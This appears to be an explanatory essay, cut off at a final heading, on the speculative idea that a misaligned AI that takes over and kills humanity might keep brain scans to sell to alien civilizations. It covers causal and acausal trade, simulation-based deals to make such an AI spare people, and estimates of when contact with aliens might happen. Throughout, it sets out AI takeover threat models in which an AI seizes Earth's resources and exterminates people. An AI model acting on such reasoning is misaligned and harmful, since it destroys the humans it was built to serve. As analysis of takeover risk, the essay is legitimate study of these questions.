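# Stored human minds as goods for trade with alien civilizations

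## The idea and the steps of the argument

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers wanted. Much of the writing on AI risk asks what such a system would do with human beings after taking over the world. The usual answers are that it would kill everyone, or that it would let some people live because it cared about them slightly. A less familiar answer is that it would kill people but keep scans of their brains to sell to an alien civilization. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this possibility in 2022, and it has since become a small part of the dispute over whether an AI takeover would leave anyone alive.

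In this scenario, an AI that is indifferent to people takes over and starts to use the Earth's matter and energy for its own ends. Before or while it destroys the human population, it scans human brains finely enough to capture each person's memories and character, and stores the scans. It then spreads through space and at some point meets another civilization. That civilization, or an AI acting for it, wants the scans and trades something the first AI wants for them, such as matter or energy. The buyer then decides what happens to the people, and might give them somewhere to live.

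Each file is a stored mind, a record of a person's brain detailed enough that a computer could in principle run the person from it. A stored mind does nothing and feels nothing until a computer runs it. It then becomes a running mind, which thinks, and has experiences if such minds can have them. The scenario assumes that an AI capable of taking over the world could make such records.

AI 2027, a forecasting scenario published in 2025, describes an AI storing human minds but not trading them. In one of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in 2030, drones kill the few survivors, and robots scan the victims' brains. The robots store the copies for later study or revival, in the same memory bank as plant and animal genomes. The scenario also mentions theoretical reasons to expect no aliens for about fifty million light years beyond the edge of the galaxy. An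 AI could therefore store minds for other reasons and learn only much later that someone would trade for them.

### Why an indifferent AI would otherwise spare no one

The standard example of an indifferent AI is the paperclip maximizer, whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Paperclips stand for any goal that doesn't involve people. Such an AI is not hostile to humanity, so one might ask why it wouldn't leave the Earth alone and mine asteroids instead.

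Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, answered that the AI can take both the asteroids and the Earth, provided that the living world yields more energy than the AI spends getting at it. Soares estimated from memory that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as one could collect from sunlight on the same area in a day. Extra energy early on would let the AI start faster and reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them away. The AI could also kill people indirectly, since the Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the sun in solar collectors. Soares added that the AI would have a security reason to kill people, because those who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival.

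People could offer to work or to trade, but Soares expected this to fail too. Once the AI can rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that needs no payment, it gains more by doing so. Similarly, the number of horses fell steeply after the invention of the car, and those that remain are kept largely because people like them.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed some of the details in a comment replying to Soares. He considered the energy in the biosphere negligible and thought it more plausible that industry growing at full speed would ruin the climate. His main objection was to the starting assumption. An advanced AI's preferences may well be messy, and Christiano saw no good reason to be confident that they would include no concern at all for the civilization that made it. There is less dispute about what would follow if the assumption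 were true. Ryan Greenblatt, who is otherwise sceptical that a takeover would kill everyone, agreed in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that all humans would die if the AIs held effectively all power, did not care about people and had no outside incentive to keep them.

Selling stored minds is an outside incentive of this kind, and it avoids the problems living people pose for the AI. A mind stored as a file needs no biosphere or sunlight and cannot build a rival superintelligence. The reasons Soares gives for why an AI would kill everyone are therefore compatible with the AI keeping copies of their minds, and it needs only some positive reason to do so.

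### Where the idea comes from

Alexey Turchin, of the Foundation Science for Life Extension, wrote an early version of the argument, addressed to the AI itself. *Message to any future AI* (Turchin, 2017) collects about 40 arguments that exterminating humanity would be against an AI's own interests. They are meant to persuade an AI that is still improving itself and is not yet superintelligent. One section advises the AI that if it has to kill people, it should do so reversibly.

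The commercial motive is explicit in the September 2021 revision of *Message to Any Future AI*, where Turchin (2021) suggested that the AI could preserve some humans as an asset, either to trade information about them with alien AIs or to sell them to a benevolent AI. This is one item in a list of possible uses for people, which also includes sorting garbage and serving as uploaded components of the AI's own mind. Another item involves aliens but no sale, since the AI might want to simulate human history to work out what sorts of alien AI it should expect to meet.

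Turchin supported the suggestion with an argument from irreversibility. Each person carries a great deal of unique information, which may take few resources to preserve by uploading and be almost impossible to reconstruct once lost. An AI can always delete the information later, but if it does so now, it gives up any use it might have discovered. Turchin therefore advised freezing the brains, or at least scanning them and keeping the contents almost forever. This argument gives an AI a reason to keep human minds even if it has no particular buyer in mind. But it applies equally to beetles and coastlines, and an AI cannot keep a perfect record of everything. The prospect of a sale matters because it might be a reason to favor human minds over the rest.

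Soares, by contrast, reached the idea while arguing against the hopeful view that a paperclip maximizer would leave humanity a few stars because of its decision theory. People who suggested this had in mind logical decision theory, a family of theories on which an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Such agents can cooperate in some situations where more conventional ones would betray each other. In a 2022 essay that included a few paragraphs by Yudkowsky, Soares replied that they cooperate only when doing so gets them more of what they want, and that people who build a paperclip maximizer by accident have given it no reason to repay them.

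As a qualification, Soares granted in that essay that the AI might save the brain scans in case it later met aliens willing to trade paperclips for them, and that friendly aliens might then set aside a small region for the scanned people to live in. But Soares refused to call this a bargain between humanity and the AI. Humanity would have lost its own future and everything it could have built in the reachable universe, and would depend on aliens who happened to be competent and compassionate.

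Soares made a limited concession on this point in a 2023 exchange with Christiano. Christiano's comment did not mention a sale of brain scans, but Soares raised the subject in reply, agreed that such scenarios "are plausible", and added that people who ask why an AI would kill them usually have something simpler in mind. Further down the thread, Soares listed the sale among several "galaxy-brained" (roughly, over-clever) reasons for survival and called them relatively implausible. Soares also admitted to having thought little about whether the most likely outcome was an asteroid turned into a computer, an alien zoo or plain oblivion, because Soares considered the loss of humanity's wider future far more important. These comments do not rule the idea out, but they also do not give a probability for it.

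Two years later, Greenblatt included the idea in a more general scheme, which distinguished two sources from which an AI could acquire a small motive to keep humans alive. The AI might care about them itself, or other parties might compensate it for keeping them. The second source includes causal trade with aliens the AI ends up meeting, where the parties can reach each other with signals or goods, and acausal trade, where the parties never interact and each acts on a prediction of the other. Greenblatt ran out of time to discuss these in detail, so the list establishes the sale as a candidate but does little to show how strong a candidate it is. The list is also mainly about living humans. Greenblatt noted that keeping people only as uploads would take fewer resources than keeping their bodies alive, and stored minds that nobody runs should take fewer still.

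In answer to the question *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat survival scenarios in general as niche possibilities and the death of everyone as overwhelmingly more likely. They do not mention aliens there. Turchin has since turned to contact with aliens before any AI takeover. In *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*, Miller and Turchin (2025) discuss sending a warning signal into space. They also argue that listening for alien messages, which they would normally advise against, becomes a plausible last resort for people who expect to build a paperclip maximizer, since aliens who had aligned their own AI might offer the only way to avoid extinction.

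### The five premises

None of these authors sets the argument out in steps, and most of them give it a sentence or two. Its conclusion is that a misaligned AI would make and keep records of human brains for the sake of a later sale. To get there it requires at least the following:

1. The AI expects contact with another civilization, or considers contact probable enough to plan for.
2. Some party that it meets would pay for human minds.
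3. That party can tell real stored minds from fakes, and the AI can make sure of its payment.
4. The payment that the AI expects exceeds the cost of making the records and keeping them.
5. The AI is patient and careful enough to act on all this.

The first three premises feed into the fourth. Let *p*₁ be the probability of contact, *p*₂ the probability that someone the AI meets would pay, given contact, and *p*₃ the probability that the exchange succeeds, given a willing buyer. If *B* is the value of the payment to the AI and *C* the full cost of the records, then premise 4 holds when

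*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *B* > *C*.

The AI therefore does not need to think a sale is likely. If it puts each of the three probabilities at, say, one in a hundred, the chance of a completed sale is one in a million. The files are then still worth keeping if the payment is worth more than a million times what they cost. But because the probabilities multiply, a single one close to zero can defeat the argument, however high the others are. For example, having many potential customers does not help an AI that cannot prove its files are genuine.

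*C* has to include delay as well as storage. Scanning billions of brains takes time, and the AI may have to hold back its expansion meanwhile. In the related case of keeping living people alive, Greenblatt thought the slowdown was probably the largest part of the cost.

Premise 3 also assumes that the alien buyer is strong enough to defend what it owns, or at least to make conquest take more resources than a purchase would. Soares expected an AI to dismantle people instead of trading with them once it could gain more that way, and the same reasoning applies to aliens. An AI that could easily seize the buyer's resources would have no need to trade for them.

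Premise 5 is easy to overlook because people tend to picture a superintelligence as a flawless calculator. Greenblatt described three reasons an AI with a small motive to keep humans alive might still fail to do so, and all three also apply to storing minds. The AI may be impatient, and consider a month's delay now far worse than losing the tiny share of eventual resources that the month represents. Several AIs may be competing in an industrial race that they cannot coordinate to slow, so any AI that stops to scan brains falls behind. Or the AI may never get round to it. Human organizations are notoriously bad at attending to very small priorities unrelated to their main business, even when these would take very few resources, and Greenblatt thought it possible, though unlikely, that AIs would share this failing. Impatience is arguably a bigger problem here than in Greenblatt's case, because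 the AI must scan the brains before they are gone but gets nothing in return until after contact with aliens.

The premises do not require the AI to be kind. A paperclip maximizer would have reason to keep stored human minds if it expected to trade them for paperclips, even if it cared nothing for the people themselves. In this respect the argument is more robust than the hope that an AI will care a little about its makers. Soares considered it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity and discard the original. An AI that planned to sell human minds could not sell the imitation instead if the buyer wanted the original and could recognize it.

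The argument requires a buyer that wants human minds, so it has to explain the buyer's motive instead of the AI's. One reader of Soares's essay asked why an alien zoo should be any more plausible than a zoo kept by the AI itself, then suggested that there may be many alien civilizations, so a few might care about humans even if the average one does not. But a buyer could also want human minds for other reasons, such as experiments. The five premises would be just as true in that case, and an AI indifferent to people would have no reason to prefer a kinder buyer unless that buyer offered more.

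## How trade after contact differs from deals with minds one never meets

An AI that has taken over the Earth could benefit from preserving human beings through two kinds of trade, only one of which involves meeting the trading partner. Suppose a paperclip maximizer has kept scans of human minds and meets an alien civilization that offers the matter of ten stars for them. The AI sends the files, the aliens hand over the stars, and the AI turns the stars into paperclips. This is causal trade, because each party gives something up to get the other to deliver something in return.

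Suppose instead that the interested civilization lives in another universe, or so far away that no signal will ever pass between it and the AI. It wants the AI to spare the people here. It reasons that AIs like this one probably exist and want paperclips, and it makes paperclips in its own territory if it predicts that such an AI would spare its makers in return. The AI reasons that such a civilization probably exists, and leaves the Earth alone. This is called acausal trade, and neither party ever finds out whether it was right. *Acausal trade*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, points out that the parties may not even have direct evidence of each other's existence.

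| | Sale to an alien at the border | Deal with a civilization in another universe |
|---|---|---|
| What each side must know | What the other has and will accept, which they can find out by talking | How likely the other is to exist, what it wants and how it responds to predictions, all from reasoning alone |
| How each checks performance | The buyer inspects the files, and the AI sees whether the stars change hands | Neither can look, so each relies on its prediction |
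| When payment comes | After contact, possibly very long after the scan | Whenever the payer chooses, and nothing ever reaches the AI |
| What the AI must value | Paperclips it can make with what it receives | Paperclips in places it will never reach |
| Which decision theory the AI needs | Any, including one that considers only the effects of acts | One on which its choice bears on what distant predictors do |

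An acausal trader cannot count on reputation, retaliation or a court to stop the other party from taking the benefit and doing nothing in return. According to the wiki entry, a good enough predictor would have foreseen such cheating and withheld its own side of the deal. But if each party simulates the other, each simulation has to contain a simulation of the simulator, and so on. *Acausal normalcy* describes how the parties can avoid this infinite regress by writing arguments or formal proofs about each other, which can be self-supporting.

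### Which decision theory each deal needs

Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected effects. An AI that follows it can take part in a border sale from beginning to end without considering who might be predicting it. It scans a brain and keeps the file because doing so makes it more likely to have something to sell later. When it meets the aliens, it sends them the file in exchange for stars. It may need an ordinary commercial safeguard against a buyer who takes the file and gives nothing in return.

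The same AI would refuse the distant deal, because sparing the Earth would mean giving up a planet without causing any more paperclips to exist in the other universe. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) points out that agents using causal decision theory will not cooperate with agents they cannot interact with, and adds that it would be foolish for anyone to cooperate with them, since they would not return the favour. A distant civilization that understood this AI would therefore not make paperclips for it.

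Other decision theories allow the deal. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, including news about what others are doing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If two programs with identical source code play this game, each program's choice is strong evidence about the other's. As Treutlein (2023) explains in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, evidential decision theory recommends cooperation here, and so do functional decision theory (Soares and Yudkowsky's formulation of logical decision theory) and some variants of causal decision theory.

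But an AI with a suitable decision theory will not cooperate with just anyone. In the 2022 essay, Soares described such an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. The agent betrays the rock, because the rock will do the same thing either way. For the AI to cooperate, the other party's behavior has to depend on the AI's choice, although the dependence can be weak if the stakes are high. Soares's example was Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in a box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. Leaving the thousand is worthwhile if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. If a distant civilization made paperclips for every AI regardless of how it behaved, the AI would have no reason to cooperate with it either.

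### The case for discussing the nearer buyer

Soares and Yudkowsky advised people who place their hopes in trade to think about aliens buying stored minds at the border rather than distant buyers. Both kinds of trade depend on someone caring enough about humans to pay for them. The distant kind also requires the buyers to simulate the AI, verify what it would do, and pay it through distant acts that it values and can verify. These extra requirements add nothing to the hope, and Soares and Yudkowsky think they give people many more chances to make an optimistic mistake. For instance, the aliens may very well not be nice, which is a problem for both kinds of trade but is easier to overlook when one is busy with the logic of mutual prediction.

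They also argued that making paperclips takes the fewest resources in a universe that already contains an active paperclip maximizer, and building a flourishing civilization takes the fewest in a universe with a friendly AI. A coalition of kind beings spread across many universes would therefore do most of its good in universes with a friendly AI. A buyer who meets the AI at the border can also ask what it wants and offer exactly that. A distant trading partner may have to divide its resources among paperclips, gold obelisks and everything else an unknown AI might value.

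The advice about confusion is sound, but it does not show that deals with minds one never meets would fail. The economic argument is stronger, but it applies mainly to large purchases, and defenders of acausal trade usually ask for a planet or less.

### Paying the AI through simulations

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) sets out a detailed proposal of this modest kind and traces the basic idea to a 2007 mailing-list post by Rolf Nelson. In worlds where humanity aligns its AI and settles much of the universe, people would spend a small part of their resources simulating civilizations that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations would be good enough that a young AI, just able to take over its world, could not tell them from reality.

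The simulators then watch what each AI does after its takeover. To pass, it must prevent anyone from building a rival AI, leave the humans otherwise unharmed, and rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to tell whether it is in a simulation. If it complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it starts killing people or testing whether the world is real, they stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

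An AI that takes over Earth would not know whether it was in the real world or a simulation. Let *r* be the probability it assigns to being in the real world. If it spares humanity, it gives up one planet if the world is real and gains ten if the world is a simulation, so sparing humanity is worthwhile when 10 × (1 − *r*) > *r*, or when *r* is below about 91%. Matolcsi regarded this as equivalent to acausal trade between the worlds where alignment succeeds and those where it fails. But the simulation version may also work on an AI that considers only the effects of its actions, because good behavior inside a simulation does cause the reward. He defended spending resources on the simulations for this reason, since the first AI to take over might not be a sophisticated decision theorist.

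Soares replied that if an AI cares about the total number of paperclips in reality, the number of simulated copies of itself is irrelevant. Even if humanity survived in one world out of a billion and simulated the AI a trillion times there, the AI could make more paperclips by taking its own universe than by accepting a small reward in a billionth of reality. Greenblatt pointed out that the humans were asking for only about a planet, not the universe. If sparing them takes less than a hundred-millionth of the AI's universe and gets it a millionth of another one, the AI gains more than it gives up. Soares admitted misreading the offer and withdrew this part of the objection, but still held that the number of simulations made no difference.

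An AI that cares only about its own experiences would behave differently, because the number of copies would matter to it. Soares considered the scheme a threat in that case, and expected a sensible AI to ignore it to avoid encouraging more threats. Matolcsi disagreed, because he intended even the uncooperative AIs to end up glad to have been created.

The survivors also might not keep their side of the deal. Matolcsi wanted to commit himself while he was still afraid for his family, because once safe, he might find better uses for ten planets. One commenter compared this to a child vowing to spend all his adult wealth on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi answered that an adult probably would keep a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money that way.

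### Finding the civilization that died

Even a willing payer has to direct its payment to the right place. Matolcsi's payers are mostly humans in other branches of a quantum multiverse. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, chance events at the smallest scale split the world into branches, each with a certain weight. Soares doubted that the surviving branches would have enough weight to help the others.

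Suppose humanity could have survived only if 75 quantum coin tosses had all come up heads. The surviving branches then have 1/2⁷⁵ of the weight of the branches where everyone died, or about one part in 4 × 10²². Even if the survivors give up everything they own, they can offer the AI in each of those branches only that fraction of a universe. Soares treated this as the point at which they can no longer offer a single star. He elsewhere put a star system at about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe's resources, which would move the threshold to about 80 tosses. The calculation assumes that a paperclip maximizer values every additional star as much as the first.

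Soares answered the objection that humanity's chances are better than one in 10²² by distinguishing a person's uncertainty from the weight of the branches. Someone can reasonably give humanity a 20% chance even if the outcome is already the same in nearly every branch, because they don't know which outcome it is.

Greenblatt and Matolcsi thought this hard to reconcile with working on AI safety at all. Quantum randomness decades ago helped determine which people were born. If a single researcher's existence lowers the risk by even one part in ten billion, one lucky event is enough to save a far larger share of branches than 1/2⁷⁵. Soares agreed that 75 tosses could very likely change the outcome if one went back fifty years, and explained that the figure was only the threshold for buying a star. But if one goes back further, the survivors are different people, who have many more lost civilizations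 to look after and less reason to favor this one.

They would also have trouble telling which civilizations had been real. Soares compared this to a gas that someone compressed into the corner of a chamber long ago and then released. The gas now fills the chamber, and anyone who measures its pressure and temperature can describe a plausible arrangement of its particles, but hardly any of those arrangements would return to the corner if time ran backwards. To find one that would, an observer more or less has to simulate the gas from the start. Similarly, a distant buyer can easily imagine a civilization destroyed by its own AI, but nearly all the civilizations it imagines will have had almost no weight in the actual multiverse.

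This uncertainty, or entropy, can also be measured in coin tosses, and each additional toss halves what the payer can direct to any one real civilization. If one related branch in a billion survives, that alone is equivalent to about 30 tosses. Soares guessed that the survivors might have another 50 tosses of uncertainty left even after an enormous effort. With 80 tosses in total, they could not buy a star. Soares also found it quite believable that a thousand tosses would be left, in which case they could buy practically nothing.

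Soares later gave up this argument. While the two were working out the terms of a bet Matolcsi had proposed on it, Matolcsi persuaded him that the payers' uncertainty need not be so damaging. The payers could wait until a real alien species in their territory was about to launch a misaligned AI, and use that as their sample. Even if they sampled much more widely, an AI that could not tell whether it was a sample should still accept the deal, because AIs that accept together end up controlling more of reality. Soares still thought that fooling a superintelligence about its place in the universe would be very hard in practice.

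Soares also argued that the scheme now amounted to a sale to local aliens. Simulators who hide, and pay an AI two stars if it gives one to its makers, could instead introduce themselves, buy the makers for one star and give the makers the other, with the same result and no deception. Matolcsi still wanted some purely artificial simulations, because they might influence an AI that had learned there were no friendly aliens within reach. This is an advantage of acausal deals, since a border sale requires contact.

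When an AI brings the scans to a buyer, the buyer does not have to search through possible histories for the right civilization and the people who died. It need not even have suspected that they existed. The buyer still has to check that the scans are genuine, but it has only one set of files to check.

### Insurance between civilizations

In the comments on Matolcsi's essay, Greenblatt offered a different reason for someone to pay. In Greenblatt's example, three inhabited planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to their AI. Nobody knows which planets will keep control, and every population would give up a thousandth of its future resources to avoid being killed. They would all benefit from agreeing that any planet that keeps control will pay the AIs on the others to spare their makers. The agreement would reduce each population's chance of dying from one in two to one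 in eight, because everyone survives unless all three planets lose control.

Since the planets cannot talk beforehand, each has to act as if it had signed an insurance agreement. A survivor pays even after learning that it is safe, because a civilization that would refuse then could not have expected help from the others. Greenblatt put all three planets in one universe, where the winners can eventually reach the losers and pay their AIs directly. The payment in this example is therefore an ordinary trade at the border, although the agreement behind it is acausal. Such insurance could give aliens at the border a reason to buy human minds even if they felt no particular affection for them. Soares eventually accepted that a non-negligible share of buyers might be fulfilling such an obligation.

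Soares's main objection was that competent civilizations would not want to join. Nobody would share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a throat tumor, and he saw a civilization heading for a takeover as being in much the same condition. Greenblatt replied that people would want to join at age ten, before any of them had started smoking. Similarly, a civilization that does not yet know whether it is competent should want the agreement, and under logical decision theory it should still honor the agreement after finding out. Soares thought this asked competent civilizations to ignore what makes them competent, and that they would rightly be suspicious.

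They also disagreed about how correlated failures would be across civilizations. If alignment is too hard for civilizations like ours, nearly all the members of the pool die and the few survivors cannot cover the claims. Greenblatt thought that even in the worst tenth of the cases where our own world is lost, more than 0.1% of similar civilizations would keep control, and that this would be enough. In Soares's summary of the scheme, members commit a millionth of their resources, one in a thousand survives, and the AI receives a thousand times what it gives the humans, who would then get a trillionth of a universe. People could live well on that, but a rival bidder might offer the AI more to do something else with them, and alien insurers might buy something that humans would not recognize as a rescue.

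Greenblatt accepted the summary and agreed that kindness was more likely than insurance to provide the resources for human survival. As a wild guess, he put the chance that insurance would matter at 35%, provided that kindness had not already supplied most of those resources. The scheme seems coherent to me only to the extent that civilizations keep agreements they never made, and nobody has yet observed a civilization doing so.

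### Cooperation without a partner in mind

Evidential cooperation in large worlds does not require a particular trading partner. In Treutlein's account, the universe is probably so large that it contains many agents who reason much as we do but have different goals. If I give some weight to their goals, that is evidence that they are giving some weight to mine. Everyone can gain from this if, for example, each goal has diminishing returns, so that the last resources spent on it in one place would achieve more for someone else's goal.

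Treutlein turned this into a bargaining model. When the number of agents is large, what an agent does for itself in its own universe is negligible beside what all the others do. With only two types of agent, the condition for a gain is simple. Let *q* be my belief that any other given agent is of the other type, *G* what I gain from each agent of that type who compromises, and *L* what I lose from each agent of my own type who does. Compromise benefits me if

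*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *L*.

If I am certain that everyone shares my goal, *q* is zero and there is nobody to trade with. In Treutlein's example with square-root returns, the gains fall roughly with the square of *q*, because each side does less for a type it considers rare and also expects less back from it. With logarithmic returns, which diminish faster, the gains shrink more slowly as *q* falls.

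For humans to benefit, a misaligned AI would have to treat its own choice as evidence about what agents who value human lives will do, and expect them to make paperclips in return. A paperclip maximizer has no diminishing returns in paperclips, so the gain would have to come from the other side caring far more about its first planet than its billionth. The AI would also have to choose humans over everything else that its fellow cooperators value. Soares's objection to a multiverse-wide coalition of friendly aliens applies here too, although the 2022 essay in which he made it did not discuss Treutlein's model. Any concern for humans is spread among a vast number of other goals, and it is unclear why a star system for the AI's makers would be chosen over them.

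Greenblatt replied that very little concern for aliens is needed. If evolved life controls 1% of the multiverse and uses a millionth of its resources to save aliens from extinction, that is a hundred-millionth of all resources, which he thought would accomplish a lot. Soares could accept the 1% but doubted the millionth, because he expected most species to use those resources on their own relatives.

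### Living people and files

Someone offering an acausal deal can make the reward depend on what the AI does during its takeover. Matolcsi, for example, has published terms under which he would give ten planets to an AI that left people alone on Earth, with deductions in proportion to the number it killed. He would give only two to an AI that killed everyone but ran their uploads in a virtual environment, and only if he was satisfied that the copies had experiences like those of the originals. An AI that took such offers seriously would have a reason to keep people alive now, or at least to run their uploads.

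A buyer that meets the AI at the border of its territory may arrive millions of years later, and can then buy only what the AI kept. It might have preferred living humans, and an AI that foresaw this might keep some. But stored minds are enough for a sale and take far fewer resources to keep. Matolcsi estimated that delaying its departure from Earth by a year would lose an AI at most a hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach. A distant buyer who wanted people left alive would have to make up for that loss. Greenblatt estimated that eventually running uploads in a reasonable way would take far less than 10⁻²⁵ of the universe.

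Timing is also a problem for the deals that favor living people. Greenblatt noted that sparing humans burdens the AI most during and just after its takeover, when it may not yet be good at predicting distant civilizations. If those civilizations know that its early decisions cannot depend on theirs, they have no reason to reward those decisions. An AI in doubt could scan everyone, kill them and think about acausal trade afterwards, reviving people if it concluded that someone was offering something in return. It would have lost Matolcsi's ten planets by then, but it would still have the scans to trade.

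## How likely contact is, and how long it would take

Contact here means that an AI expanding from Earth and another expanding civilization come within reach of each other's signals. The AI can then sell stored minds without either side visiting the other, because a stored mind is data and can be sent by radio or laser. The buyer can pay without shipping anything, by giving up stars near the border or making the paperclips itself. The chance of contact (*p*₁ in the inequality above) therefore depends mainly on how far apart expanding civilizations are and how far a signal or a probe can travel.

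### The edge of the reachable universe

The expansion of the universe is speeding up. Physicists attribute this to dark energy, a form of energy that fills empty space. As a result, neither light nor anything else leaving Earth today will ever reach some galaxies, because the space in between grows faster than light can cross it. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines this limit, the cosmic event horizon, as the distance light can travel between now and the end of the universe. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph of a tiny patch of sky, are already beyond it, though we still see them as they were billions of years ago.

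Let *a*(*t*) be the size of the universe at time *t* relative to its size today. The distance to the horizon is then

*D* = *c* × ∫ d*t* / *a*(*t*), taken from now to the end of time.

Because the universe is expanding, even light that travels forever will cover only a finite distance, measured at today's scale. A light year crossed after the universe has doubled in size counts as half a light year at that scale, and later contributions shrink quickly enough that the total stays finite. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook estimates that we can affect about 4.5% of the volume of the observable universe, a region with a radius of about 16.5 billion light years. Probes that keep up half the speed of light would get half as far and reach an eighth of the volume. By about 150 billion years after the Big Bang, travel will be possible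 only within groups of galaxies that gravity holds together.

The horizon limits how far an AI from Earth can go, but the AI can meet civilizations that started beyond it if those civilizations are expanding toward Earth. If both sides expand at nearly the speed of light, they can meet if they started up to 33 billion light years apart. At half that speed, the limit is 16.5 billion light years.

These figures assume that dark energy stays constant. In 2025 the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps the positions of galaxies, reported that its data combined with other measurements fit a changing dark energy better than a constant one. In the best fits, dark energy has weakened over the last few billion years. The evidence fell short of the usual standard for a discovery in physics.

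Weaker dark energy would push the horizon outwards, and might remove it. According to *On horizons and the cosmic landscape*, a universe that expands forever has an event horizon if and only if the integral above is finite. If the universe eventually grows in proportion to *t*ᵖ, the integral is finite when *p* is greater than 1, which is also the condition for the expansion to keep accelerating. Dark energy could therefore weaken a good deal and still leave a horizon. If it faded completely, *p* would fall to 2/3, the integral would be infinite, and an AI from Earth could in time reach any galaxy. Lacki (2016) points out in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* that the horizon would instead collapse under "phantom" dark energy, which grows stronger as the universe expands and makes the universe infinitely large in a finite time.

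DESI's measurements of past expansion do not settle what dark energy will do over the next hundred billion years. This makes little difference to a meeting in the next two billion years, because on the standard theory the universe will grow by only about 14% in that time. The limit on how distant a reachable civilization can be matters much more if the nearest customers are close to that limit.

### Why humanity might be early

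The best-known estimate of the distance between expanding civilizations comes from Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call aliens "loud" or "grabby" if they expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the regions they control, and "quiet" otherwise. An AI that takes over its home planet and spreads through space would normally be loud.

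Their argument builds on a model that the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. Evolution had to complete several steps to produce beings like us, and some of them may have been hard. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, defines a hard step as one that is unlikely to happen within the time available. If there are *n* hard steps, the chance that a planet has completed them all by time *T* grows as *T*ⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance of completing them. Medical researchers use the same model for cancer, which typically requires six or seven unlikely mutations in a single cell.

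Humanity seems to have appeared unusually early. About 95% of stars will outlast the sun, some lasting two thousand times as long, so if their planets are habitable, nearly all civilizations should arise in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculated that if evolving a civilization takes six hard steps, humanity would be among the earliest 11% of civilizations even if no planet stayed habitable for more than ten billion years. If some planets stay habitable for over a trillion years, we would be in the first 1%.

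"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" argues that humanity appeared early because it could not have appeared after loud aliens took over. In this account, loud aliens will fill the universe fairly soon, and no new civilization can start in a region they already hold. Any civilization that sees an empty sky must therefore have arisen before they arrived, however habitable the universe would otherwise have been later.

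The model has three parameters, which Hanson and colleagues fit to different observations:

- **The number of hard steps** comes from the history of the Earth. If *e* hard steps have to fit into 5.4 billion years, each takes about 5.4/(*e* + 1) billion years on average, and so does the time left over at the end. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left on Earth, which gives *e* ≈ 4. The first life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which gives *e* ≈ 12. They use six as a cautious middle value and treat anything from three to twelve as plausible.
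- **The rate at which loud civilizations appear** comes from today's date. If humanity has some chance of becoming loud within the next ten million years, today is roughly a random draw from the dates when loud civilizations begin. This holds even if humanity never does become loud. Similarly, a traveller on a strange planet can estimate its gravity from how high a jump would probably go, without jumping.
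- **The speed of expansion** comes from the empty sky. By the time a typical loud civilization begins, others already control a third to a half of the universe. If they expanded slowly, we should see their regions, most of which would look much larger than the full moon. If they expand at close to the speed of light, hardly anyone gets to see them, because the aliens arrive soon after their light does. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit our empty sky badly, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that loud aliens travel at more than half of it.

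One simulation scattered a hundred million possible origins of loud civilizations at random through a block of space and time, then deleted every origin in a region that an earlier civilization had already reached. In the resulting pattern, each loud civilization ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

The wait depends on the assumed number of hard steps and the speed of expansion. With six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of the estimates runs from 0.5 to 2.2 billion years. With twelve steps and three quarters of the speed of light, it runs from 0.2 to 0.9 billion years. Only 1% of meetings happen within 19 million years under the first set of assumptions, or within 6 million years under the second. In the slower scenario, at least three quarters of loud civilizations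 would already see another when they began, so an empty sky fits the faster scenario better.

The estimate of how fast aliens expand assumes that we could see them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions this, because a civilization could expand without becoming conspicuous. A survey called G-HAT looked for galaxies that give off most of their starlight as waste heat and found no obvious examples, but this is evidence only against conspicuous civilizations. If quiet expansion is common, our not seeing aliens no longer shows that they travel fast. The fact that none has reached us still limits how many there can be. Hanson and colleagues accept that the visible changes might be too subtle for us to have noticed, in which case expansion could be slower. The AI could trade just as well with an inconspicuous civilization, though it might take longer to arrive.

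The AI would also meet any civilizations that had stayed at home. They would be poor trading partners, since it could probably take what they own without paying. They may also be very scarce. Under the middle assumptions of Hanson and colleagues, we should expect our galaxy to have ever had even one other civilization only if quiet civilizations, which stay at home, outnumber loud ones, which expand, by more than ten thousand to one.

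### From density to waiting time

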